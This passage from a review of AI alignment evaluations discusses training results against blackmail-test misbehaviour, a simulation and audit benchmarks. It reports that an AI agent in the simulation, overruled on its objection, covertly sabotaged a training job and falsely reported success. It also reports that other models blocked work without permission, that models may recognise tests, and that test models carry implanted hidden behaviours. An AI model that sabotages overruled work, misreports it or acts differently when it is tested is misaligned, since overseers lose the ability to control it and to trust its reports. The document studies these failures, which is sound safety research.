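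*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's own account of the training. Anthropic first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists temptation in scenarios much like the test. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and nearly tripling the training data lowered it to about 1%.

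Training on a very different dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced similarly low scores on the blackmail test with a twenty-eighth of the data. It also led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to the test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

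This is the clearest published case of two models with similar scores and different dispositions. It also suggests that a low score is stronger evidence about a model's disposition when the training data look nothing like the test. Kutasov and colleagues limit their claim to the first kind in the table, saying that the 0% score for Opus 4.5 is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

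In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar gap in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. As Dubiński and colleagues report, safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models acted as agents.

#### New scenarios

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which an AI agent works for a team trying to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The project leader has overruled the agent's objection to the work. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly zeroed the vectors that specified what to remove. The training job finished normally but removed nothing, and the agent reported success. A developer who relied on that report would have wrongly announced that the representations had been removed.

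Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. None of the Claude models intervened covertly, but Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the work without permission and then told the team in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.7 in 2. These results are consistent with the zero score for blackmail, but that score doesn't support the broader claim that the models no longer act against instructions.

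Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by refining them against particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find a version that makes that model fail. Also, with only 20 runs, a model that sabotages its work in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no sabotage. Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs.

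Developers can measure how much evidence a clean audit provides by auditing models with known dispositions. AuditBench, which Anthropic's researchers released in March 2026, contains 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours for this purpose. Suppose an audit finds the behaviour in 60% of such models and never raises a false alarm. If a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a similar hidden behaviour, a clean audit lowers that to about 4%. The 4% figure holds only if dispositions that arise by accident are as easy to find as those that researchers planted.
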